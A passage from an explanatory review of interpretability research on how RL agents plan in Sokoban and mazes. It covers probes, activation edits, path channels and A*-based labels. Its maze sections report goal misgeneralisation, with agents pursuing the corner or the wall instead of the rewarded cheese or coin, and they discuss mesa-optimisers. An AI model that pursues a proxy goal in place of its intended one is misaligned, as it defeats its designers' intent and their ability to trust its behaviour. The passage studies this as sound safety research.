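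Taufeeque and colleagues report an F1 of 86.4% for box direction and 72.3% for agent direction. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table because they come from harder levels and use a different agent label and a different way of combining the classes. Both studies found box movements easier to predict than agent movements. Bush and colleagues found that most mistakes in decoded agent paths involve walking between pushes, and they suspect that the agent plans the box movements first and its own route afterwards. This is plausible because open floor often offers several equally short routes, so settling on one early wouldn't help the network.

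The box probe also predicted at least 90% of the agent's box moves fifty steps before they happened. This figure counts only moves that happened, so a probe that drew arrows everywhere could also score well, but the box probe's F1 score, which penalises false arrows, makes that explanation unlikely.

These scores are a poor measure of how well an agent plays. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network with no memory, which solved 59.4% of the medium levels compared with the DRC agent's 76.6%. A box probe on the ResNet scored 84.5%, almost as high as the probe on the DRC agent. The ResNet probe had more activations as input, which may have raised its score. A probe can also score well on a weak agent, because an agent can follow a bad plan as predictably as a good one.

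### Optimal solutions from A\* search

Behavioural labels can't measure how difficult a level is, but a solver can. Taufeeque and colleagues used A\*, a search method that keeps a list of positions it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest estimated total cost:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the number of moves made to reach position s, and h(s) is an estimate of how many remain. Their estimate adds up the Manhattan distance from each box to its nearest target:

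h(s) = Σ_b min_t (|x_b − x_t| + |y_b − y_t|)

where b runs over the boxes and t over the targets. In the small level, the box is two squares from the target, so h = 2, although the solution takes four moves because the agent has to walk round the box first. A push moves one box by one square, so h can never exceed the true number of remaining moves. This guarantees that the first complete solution A\* settles on is a shortest one. Solving a level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on one processor, and the researchers have published the solutions.

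For each level, the solver gives the length of the optimal solution and the number of positions A\* expanded, meaning it generated all the moves from them. Taufeeque and colleagues compared both numbers with the benefit of thinking steps, which are turns at the start of an episode when they force the agent to stand still while the network keeps computing.

Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels that the agent solved by 4.7 percentage points. The agent solved 6.9% of the levels only with the thinking steps and 2.2% only without them. The steps also raised its reward on another 19.0% of levels, which it solved either way, and lowered its reward on 5.3%.

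Levels that the agent could solve only with more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. But the number of positions A\* expanded had little or no relation to the number of thinking steps the agent needed. Taufeeque and colleagues take this to mean that the network and A\* rely on different heuristics.

The second result is good evidence that the network doesn't examine whole positions one at a time, in roughly the order that this A\* would. It is much weaker evidence about whether the network searches at all. The number of expanded positions depends on the estimate h, and this one ignores walls, leaves out the agent's walking and allows two boxes to be matched to the same target. With a better estimate, A\* would expand fewer positions on the same level, but the level would be no easier for the network. The network also updates every square on each tick, so it might follow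 ten routes in the time it takes to follow one. The time needed for such a parallel search would depend more on the length of the routes than on their number, as the results for solution length suggest.

Solution length doesn't settle the question either, because a long level gives the agent more chances to make a fatal mistake, so anything that improved its early moves might help more on long levels. Bush and colleagues ran a more controlled test with levels they built by hand. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end and a second target in the entrance. Another box is beside this second target, next to the agent. Pushing this box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. They made 80 levels for each corridor length (2, 6, 10 and 14 squares).

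The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, then one, two and three steps as the corridors grew. The tempting mistake comes at the start whatever the corridor's length, so extra opportunities for error can't explain the pattern. In plans decoded from these levels, the agent's route grows backwards from the far end until it reaches the entrance, and then the plan for the nearby box changes.

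The rate is about four squares of corridor per thinking step. We would expect this from a search that extends routes step by step, but also from a fixed rule that passes a "keep this clear" signal from square to square. To tell these explanations apart, we would need evidence that the network compares alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for several plans represented at the same time, or for values attached to competing plans, and found neither. They also say they can't rule out multi-step heuristics.

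### Plans that change from tick to tick

Bush and colleagues measured how the plan changes before the agent moves. They gave the agent five thinking steps (15 ticks) in 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each tick. The macro F1 for both labels rose over these ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same rise in their agent, even across the three ticks within a single move, and found that the decoded box routes also became longer.

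The rising score shows that the plan gets closer to what the agent goes on to do, though Bush and colleagues describe it as an improvement in the quality of the plan. The score would rise in the same way if an agent settled on a losing route after ten ticks and followed it. The increase in solved levels is separate evidence that the changes often improve the plan.

The decoded plans also suggest how the network builds them. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, which Bush and colleagues compare to a parallel version of bidirectional search. In some examples the plan first sends two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them. These are selected examples on hand-built levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues reached a similar account from the network's weights, without probes.

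Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, and the probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets. These routes can't be labelled from the agent's future behaviour because there is none, but we can still use the rules to check whether a route runs over open floor and ends on a target.

In other examples, they changed the walls mid-episode. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the plan changed to another route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed to use it in three of five examples. In the other two, the agent continued on a route that was still valid but no longer the best. A probe scored only on predicting behaviour would have received a perfect score for predicting that route.

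### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and propose that training favoured it because it gives the network more ticks before an irreversible push. Their original agent could not stand still, so walking was its only way to wait.

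Labelling loops needs no judgement, because a program can detect when the board has returned to an earlier state. The program found 13,702 loops on the medium levels after merging those that overlapped. Most started within the first five moves, and six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early loops.

To see whether loops coincide with bad plans, the researchers compared each step in a loop with the same time step in an episode without a loop. The figures are for the box probe on the hard levels.

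| | In loops | Outside loops |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan (at the loop's start, or the matched step) | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Average rise in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Average growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The large difference at the start fits the proposal that the agent paces when its plan is unfinished. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a plan that starts at an F1 of 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%, and the researchers matched the steps by time but not by plan quality. Matching on starting F1 as well would show whether loops are linked to faster improvement or only to worse starting plans.

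Two interventions on the agent's situation provide better evidence. In one, when the agent was about to start a loop of N steps, the researchers made it stand still for N steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the original loop for 30 steps or more, and 30 steps is the median length of a whole solution in the training set. So most loops seem to matter for the time they provide rather than for the walking itself.

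In the other, they trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents stood still, but the total number of steps they spent looping or standing still stayed about the same. This is hard to explain if the loops are accidents, though a few may be. On a hand-built level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left, which looks more like a change of plan than a pause.

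The network doesn't seem to have a clear internal signal for pacing. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a loop had an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a loop. The network may act differently when its plan is weak without representing that it is waiting.

### What a probe for the solver's plan would test

A probe trained on solver plans would test whether the network represents a correct solution, regardless of what the agent then does. We could make the labels by running A\* from each position the agent visits and recording the next push on every square along the optimal solution. Bush and colleagues used about 132,000 positions to train and test their probes. Solving that many at ten seconds each would take one processor about 15 days, so computing time isn't a serious obstacle. Several solutions can be equally short, so we would need a rule for choosing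 between them.

On levels that the agent solves by the shortest route, the two labels would be nearly identical and a probe trained on one would score well on the other, so the informative positions are those where the labels differ. In the small level, if the agent is about to push the box into the corner, the behavioural label for b1 is "left" and the solver's label is "right". If a probe can decode only "left", the error is probably in the plan. If a probe can also decode "right", the network has found the winning push but the agent doesn't make it, as in the puzzles where Leela's last layer discarded a correct move.

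Solver labels are also unavailable once the box is in the corner, because there is no solution for A\* to find. The agent still moves, so its behaviour can still be labelled. Any comparison of the two probes would therefore have to stop at the move that makes the level unsolvable, which a program can find by checking when the solver first reports that no solution remains.

Researchers could also use the rules to test a decoded plan without a new probe. A program could follow the arrows and check that each box reaches a different target and that the agent can get behind the box before each push. Taufeeque and colleagues' measure of plan length doesn't check this, because it adds up connected arrows wherever they lead. They found one level where the agent keeps pushing two boxes in turn onto one target, removing one to make room for the other. A behavioural probe could predict those pushes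 correctly, but the program would reject any plan that sent both boxes to the same target.

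## Changing a Sokoban agent's plan and tracing it in the weights

A correct forecast doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads, so researchers also edit the activations and check whether the box goes somewhere else. Damaging the network can also change where the box goes, so the experiment needs a success criterion that a damaged network is unlikely to meet. Bush and colleagues built levels that can be solved by a short route or a long one. The unedited agent takes the short route, and an edit succeeds only if the agent solves the level by the long route.

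### Levels with a short route and a long one

In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk by a short or a long route to the part of the board that holds all the boxes and targets. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each kind and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection, for a total of 200 per kind.

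The edit adds the probe's weight vectors to the 32 memory numbers of chosen squares. At every step, each square on the short route receives the vector for "never". One other square receives the vector for the direction that starts the long route, until the agent steps onto that square or pushes the box off it. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the share of levels that passed, averaged over five trained probes or five random ones.

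| Layer edited | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did far better than the random ones, especially in layer 3, but the random vectors passed surprisingly often. In layer 3 the random vectors averaged 27.8% on agent routes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Five results between 0% and 100% with that average and spread must include at least one above two thirds, so at least one random vector worked about as well as some of the probes' box vectors.

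This probably happens because the edit covers the whole short route. Any vector that makes those squares look unusable will push the agent onto the only other route, whether or not it represents "never" in the network. The pass mark rules out an agent that has broken down, but it doesn't fully distinguish adopting the plan we wrote from avoiding the squares we disturbed.

After four steps with the edit, the probe decodes a plan that follows the long route, though the researchers wrote a direction on only one square of that route. The network must have filled in the rest, which counts as evidence because the edit guarantees a changed reading only on the squares it touches.

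### The same idea on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues objected in 2024 that most of these handmade levels don't require long-term planning. They ran their own edits on states from Boxoban's hard set, with 24,000 tests for each probe, and measured how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

They also changed the edit. Adding a probe's vector raises its logit by the same amount whether the logit was already high or very low. Their method makes the smallest change to the activations *h* that brings the logit up to a chosen level α:

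h′ = h + p̂ max(0, α − h·p), where p̂ = p / ‖p‖²

Here *p* is the probe's weight vector for the wanted direction. Suppose p = (3, 4), h = (−1, 2) and α = 30. The logit is −3 + 8 = 5, which is 25 short of α. Since ‖p‖² = 25, the formula adds 25 × p/25 = (3, 4), so h′ = (2, 6) and the new logit is 6 + 24 = 30. The formula adds nothing if the logit is already above 30. The researchers also set the logits of the other directions, and of "never", to zero. They searched for the best α for each probe, because a value that is too small has no effect and one that is too large makes the agent act at random.

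| Probe | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent pushes next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average covers all three directions the agent wasn't going to choose. The best case counts a state as a success if at least one of them worked. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would lose the level, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target is elsewhere. An agent that doesn't make such a push may be using its plan properly, so it would be unfair to count this against the probe.

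The best-case figures give this explanation little support, though it is plausible, because three attempts would succeed more often than one whatever caused the failures. If each attempt on a box had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would work in 87% of states, which is more than the 82.5% observed. For the agent probe, the same calculation gives 19.8%, against 20.7% observed. A solver could test the explanation directly. We could use A\* to check whether the level is still solvable after each alternative push, then compare the success rates of safe and fatal pushes. If the agent resists only the fatal ones, the safe ones should succeed nearly every time.

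### Why the two studies disagree

Attempts to change the agent's route succeeded up to 98.8% of the time in Bush and colleagues' handmade levels, but only 7.1% of the time in the hard levels. Box routes were harder to change than agent routes in the handmade levels and easier to change in the hard ones.

The most convincing explanation comes from later work by Taufeeque and colleagues on the same network they studied in 2024. They found that the network's information about the agent's own route affects its next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the edit acts while the agent is walking to the boxes, when that information matters. A state sampled from a hard level may come in the middle of a push, when the plan for the box decides the move.

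The size of the edit matters too. Bush and colleagues edited every square of the short route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box or the agent currently was, and they suggest that the unedited squares still held the old plan, which conflicted with the edit. In one nearly empty level, they steered a box for four steps and the agent followed, but when they stopped, it switched to a shorter route. In another level, with two equally good paths, editing the agent's direction on the first step was enough to determine which path it took.

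The alternatives also differ in quality, since both routes in a handmade level lead to a solution, whereas a random change of direction in a hard level often doesn't. The studies also used different agents, with probes trained on different labels for the agent's movement. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Running the minimal-change edit on the shortcut levels would be a simple first test. If agent routes were again easy to change there, the formula would not be the cause of the low scores.

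### Future moves in single channels

The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a map of the board with one number per square. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026), Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 by eye and found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right.

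They assigned 59 channels to the plan and called them path channels. Twenty are for box moves, 10 are for agent moves, and 29 mix directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold the agent's next action, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further off. Together they can represent successive pushes on the same square, while the probe labels can record only the next one. If one box will cross a square going right and a second box will later cross it going down, the long-term "down" channel is active there well in advance, but the short-term "down" channel becomes active only after the first box has passed.

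To test the classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The network therefore lost only the stored information that it couldn't immediately recompute.

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
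| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row matters because 59 channels would be expected to do more damage than 37. When the numbers were equal, the path channels mattered about four times as much. This is good evidence that the network stores something important in them from step to step. The evidence that it stores a plan comes from the other tests, in which the researchers changed the channels according to their labels and checked whether the agent moved accordingly.

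| What the researchers edited | Share of moves redirected |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, active at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Agent probe from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

The top two rows are weak evidence of planning, because those channels hold only the move the agent is about to make and feed almost directly into the output. For the agent's route, single channels clearly beat the probe. For boxes, the scores of 86.3% and 82.5% have overlapping margins of error, and all the figures use the generous best-case rule. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes scored lower because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That may well be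 true of the agent probe, but the box scores are too close to show that it is true of the box probe.

Reading the plan from single channels is still an advance because it doesn't rely on a trained classifier, which could have computed the push itself. It also lets researchers ask which weights connect one path channel to another.

### Checking a kernel against the rules

The weights between two channels form a small grid called a kernel, which sets how much each nearby square in the first channel adds to a given square in the second. The same kernel applies at every square, so it can act as a rule such as "if a box will be pushed right off this square, expect it to be pushed right off the next one too".

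The rules of Sokoban tell us what such a kernel should look like. A push to the right moves a box exactly one square to the right. Write R for the "box right" channel and D for "box down", with x increasing to the right. Three kinds of kernel follow:

- Forward: R at (x, y) adds to R at (x + 1, y), because the box lands there and may continue.
- Backward: R at (x, y) adds to R at (x − 1, y), because the box may have come from there.
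- Turning: R at (x, y) adds to D at (x + 1, y), because the box may change direction after it lands.

In the small level with a box on b1 and a target on d1, the forward kernel starts from the box and extends "right" from b1 to c1. A box can reach d1 by a push right from c1, so the backward kernel extends "right" from c1 to b1, and the two extensions meet. A kernel that moved the activation two squares, or diagonally, would correspond to a push that the game doesn't allow, and this is visible in the weights without running the agent.

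As expected, the averaged kernels have larger weights for continuing in a straight line than for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. The encoder, which processes the picture of the board, starts the chains by activating squares around boxes, targets and the agent.

Many channels store their map of the board shifted by a square or two, so a correct kernel can look wrong until the shift is corrected. The researchers estimated each shift by testing which alignment best matched the board and the agent's later moves. They didn't use the kernels for this, so checking the kernels against the rules is still a fair test.

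But the published averages could hide exceptions. Taufeeque and colleagues say that most individual kernels are shifted versions of the ideal pattern or have an extra square or two. A stricter check would go through every pair of path channels, count how often the largest weight falls on the square that the rules predict, and compare this with pairs of channels unrelated to the plan.

The rules also require the agent to stand behind a box to push it, for example on the square to its left to push it right. These kernels can't express that condition. A kernel that only moves activation along a line will extend a route even if the agent can't carry it out. In several examples from Bush and colleagues, the decoded plan first sends a box through a corridor where the agent can't get behind it, then switches to a longer route. The network therefore seems to apply this condition somewhere, but the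 extension kernels alone don't explain how. Taufeeque and colleagues accurately call the kernels "part of a learned transition model".

### How blocked routes disappear

The forward kernel would extend the route past the target at d1 and into the wall if the network didn't add negative numbers to path channels at walls, targets and similar boundaries. The same kernels that extend a route then carry the negative numbers back along it, so a route that has run into a wall loses its last squares first and gradually disappears.

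Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20×20 level. A chain growing backwards from the target reaches a fork and goes straight on, because the kernels that extend it straight are stronger. It hits a wall, turns, and hits another wall. Negative values at the second wall then spread back towards the fork and weaken the chain. The other branch grows until it meets the chain coming from the box.

The researchers then made the negative values near the second wall positive, and the network drew a route through the wall. That is an error regardless of strategy, which makes the result unusually clean, though it comes from one level. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels where a planned square had lost more than half its activation next to a negative one. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers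 believe short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, which would explain the lower figure, but this test leaves about half of the short-term cases unexplained.

The account also led to a successful prediction about larger boards. The agent had trained only on 10×10 levels, and on much larger ones its planned routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. If kernels extend the routes, stronger kernels should extend them further. The researchers scaled up the weights that maintain and update the network's memory, and the agent solved a 40×40 version of the forked level that it had previously failed to solve. On a zigzag level, the largest size it could solve rose from 15×15 to 25×25.

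The main text gives the multiplier for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but in the appendix a factor of 1.2 solved the level, while 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop and made other activations chaotic. 1.2 seems more likely to be right. According to the appendix, the researchers scaled all the recurrent weights in the memory update, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. This supports the idea that plans fade because recurrent connections are too weak, but it doesn't single out the extension kernels as the cause.

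Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and similar extension kernels. The researchers labeled the channels in these networks with an automatic method, which agreed only moderately with their own labels on the first network (an F1 of 73.7%). They compared channels and averaged weights in the new networks but did not repeat the interventions. The results show that this design and training recipe reliably produces the same structure, but a different type of network might solve Sokoban differently.

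### Whether this counts as search

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They conclude that the agent does this through a parallel form of bidirectional search. Besides the edits, they report that among versions of the agent saved early in training, those with better probe scores also gained more from extra thinking steps. We would expect this if the plans made the extra steps useful, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation adds only a little evidence.

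Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard for search in 2024, defining it as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this. Part of their evidence came from probing for the value that the agent assigns to its position. A probe that read a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this value, while one that read single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no sign of separate values for separate plans. The number of remaining steps almost determines the value, so they suspect that the whole-layer probe counts the squares the agent is going to step on.

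Their later paper found some of what the first had looked for but not found. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both are active in the channels after the first tick. The short-term channels for different directions then suppress one another at each square, and within a couple of steps only the stronger route is left. When the researchers zeroed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. So the network represents competing plans at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

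The remaining disagreement is about whether the agent evaluates routes when it chooses between them. The later paper compares the strength of a route's activation to a value, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But activation strength doesn't measure a route's length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first. In one experiment, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each two squares from completion. It chose the 13-step route. When they left the long route three squares from completion and the short one two, it chose the short one.

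This looks like a race between routes, which can still be search. Breadth-first search, a standard way of finding the shortest path through a maze, spreads out one step at a time and stops at the first complete route. It doesn't assign values to the alternatives either, and given two half-finished routes, it too would return whichever it completed first. Anyone who excludes the agent because it has no explicit values would need to explain why breadth-first search counts as search. Unlike breadth-first search, though, this network breaks ties through a built-in preference for "down" over "right", and its choice depends on how strongly a route started.

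The later paper's further claim, that the agent settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist, is too strong for the evidence. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues and means a trained system that pursues a goal by internal optimisation. The weights explain well how the network finds a route for one box, but a Sokoban solver searches over whole positions, because moving one box can stop another from reaching a target. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on the next, or why a tiny change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

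A test of the larger claim could use levels where each box has its own open route but only one pushing order works. A solver can list the orders that succeed. If the network compares whole plans, erasing the second box's route from the path channels should change which box the agent pushes first.

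## Known goals and shortest paths in mazes

The Sokoban studies assumed that the agent was trying to put boxes on targets and investigated how it did so. In a maze the route is much easier to work out, and the harder question is where the agent is trying to go. The program that generates a maze stores its walls and its goal square, and the designer writes the reward function. Finding every shortest path takes only a few more lines of code. The program starts at the goal and gives each open square *s* a distance d(s), the number of steps from there to the goal. A move from *s* to *s′* lies on a shortest path exactly when

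d(s′) = d(s) − 1

On open floor, several moves can satisfy this at once.

Knowing a maze's goal and shortest paths does not tell us which goal a trained agent pursues. Training rewards only behaviour, and two different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every training maze.

### Trained on cheese, heading for the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one the reward specifies. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only reaching the cheese. Goal misgeneralisation differs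 from a failure of ability, in which the agent would get stuck or wander.

To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a route τ. One averages over agents that pursue some goal, and the other over "devices", which are fixed policies without a goal. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation when the reward is low but the route is more probable under the agent explanation. They tested this on routes they generated in a small gridworld where any open square could be the goal. The route of a policy that walked to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation, while the route of a policy that got stuck was slightly more probable under the device explanation. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

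The same framework gives the probability of each candidate goal R after we observe a route:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) p(R)

In the training mazes, the cheese is in the corner, so each route has the same probability whether the agent's goal is the cheese or the corner. Watching the agent in these mazes therefore cannot change the odds between "cheese" and "corner". The odds can change only in a maze where the two goals require different moves. Suppose the agent takes the turn towards its goal nine times in ten. Where the goals require different turns, each turn towards the cheese then multiplies the odds on "cheese" by 9, and each turn towards the corner divides them by 9.

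Even a maze that separates two possible goals sometimes can't show that the agent made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In training, the goal was always both yellow and a line, so whether choosing the gem is an error depends on which feature the designer meant.

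An agent's value estimate is also an unreliable guide to its goal. During training in the platform game CoinRun, the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The trained network's value estimate was highest at that end, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it, away from the position with the highest value, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy had learned something like "go right" and the value estimate something like "be at the wall", so neither had the coin as its goal.

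### The decision square

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the maze as input.

These mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. If the cheese is off the route to the corner, the path to the cheese and the path to the corner run together from the start and split at a single square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs that had a decision square and cheese outside the top-right region.

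The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, which fits neither a pure cheese-seeker nor a pure corner-seeker. Mini and colleagues therefore tested whether features of the maze predict its choice. They fitted a logistic regression on the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and on both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The regression correctly predicted the choice in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances grew.

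They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, and that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. The second claim is based on the effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. An agent that maximises reward should care only about the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. But leaving the straight-line distance out of the regression lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Among 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the coefficient for this distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in a fourth.

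The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The agent mostly goes for cheese that is near where cheese used to be. We can't tell from these statistics whether the agent has two competing goals or a single preference that combines cheese and location.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps by eye and found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

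They tested the channels by activation patching. For each of 200 mazes, they replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze and checked the agent's most probable move at the decision square. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, patching from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change that move.

| Donor maze | Most probable move changed |
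|---|---|
| Cheese in the same place | 11% |
| Cheese in a different place | 40% |

The gap supports the interpretation, and the 11% shows that the channels also carry something else. We shouldn't compare the 40% with 100%, because a new cheese position often calls for the same turn as the old one. A program could find the mazes where the correct turn changes, and the score on those would be easier to interpret.

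A stricter measurement, which averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, gave weaker support. The average change was 1.26% with cheese at a random position and 0.88% with cheese in the same place, so about 70% of the change remained when the cheese hadn't moved. Patching 11 randomly chosen channels changed the probabilities by 0.54% to 0.60%. The researchers acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate.

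### Redirecting the agent with one number

If the network reads the position of the cheese from these channels, writing a false position into them should send the agent somewhere else. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point corresponding to a target square. In many mazes the agent then ignored the real cheese and walked towards the target.

To measure this across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and scored the path from the start to that square:

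score = (π(a₁) π(a₂) … π(a_n))^(1/n)

Here π(a_i) is the probability that the edited network gives to the *i*th correct move on the path. The correct moves are unambiguous because each path is the only shortest one. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels.

These scores are not success rates. On a 20-step path, an agent that gives 99% probability to the correct move at 19 squares and 0.02% at one fork also scores 0.647, although it would almost never turn towards the target. Most squares in a maze are in corridors, where a competent agent moves correctly whatever its goal, so scoring only the forks would be more informative.

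The edit works best for targets near the path from the agent's start, at the bottom left, to the top-right corner. The score falls as targets get further from that path, but at every distance it is higher than the unedited network's. When the researchers copied in the channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent mostly went to the top right anyway. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese outside these 11 channels.

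Mini and colleagues also steered the network by adding or subtracting the difference between its activations in two mazes. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese in 100 test mazes, but adding the vector had no effect. They made a "top-right vector" by subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for a version whose path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not push the agent away. If either vector simply controlled how strongly the agent pursues a goal, we would expect it to work in both directions.

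### Where the cheese is and what the agent is after

We can check exactly whether channel 55 tracks the cheese, because the maze program stores the cheese's position. We could run the network on 10,000 mazes and count how often the channel's highest value falls on the cheese's square. Counts like this can't test the claim that the agent's goal is the cheese.

A second agent that lost reward for touching cheese would also have to represent the cheese's position, so a probe for that position could score as well on this agent as on the first. Only their behaviour would show that one approaches cheese and the other avoids it. Even the edit to channel 55 supports a claim about goals only because the researchers watched where the mouse went.

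Much of the evidence from Mini and colleagues fits the view that subtracting the cheese vector changes where the network detects cheese but not how strongly it pursues it. In two example mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, though in another maze it didn't. The vector from one maze worked in a second maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the first. A vector that weakened the pursuit of cheese in general would work wherever the cheese was.

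Two networks from the same set could help separate these explanations. One was trained with the cheese in the single top-right square and the other with it in the top-right 2×2 squares, and neither pursued cheese outside the top-right region. If channels in those networks still followed the cheese around the whole maze, then tracking the cheese would not be enough for pursuing it. If no channels followed it, the evidence for a link between tracking and pursuit would be stronger.

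### Later tests of learned goals

Varying the training levels can prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal, but how much variety is needed differs between games. In CoinRun, placing coins at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

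*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the cheese maze and uses shortest paths to calculate the best possible return in each level. If the reward for the cheese is 1 and shrinks by a factor γ with every step, then from the starting square s₀

regret = γ^d(s₀) − the agent's return

An agent that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. Training that concentrates on high-regret mazes would therefore find the mazes that separate the two goals without anyone guessing the wrong goal in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model instead, giving it the agent's routes and the mazes written as grids of numbers.

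Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested learned goals on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes, then trained 96 of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, with 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

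To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and predicted

P(A over B) = σ(score_A − score_B)

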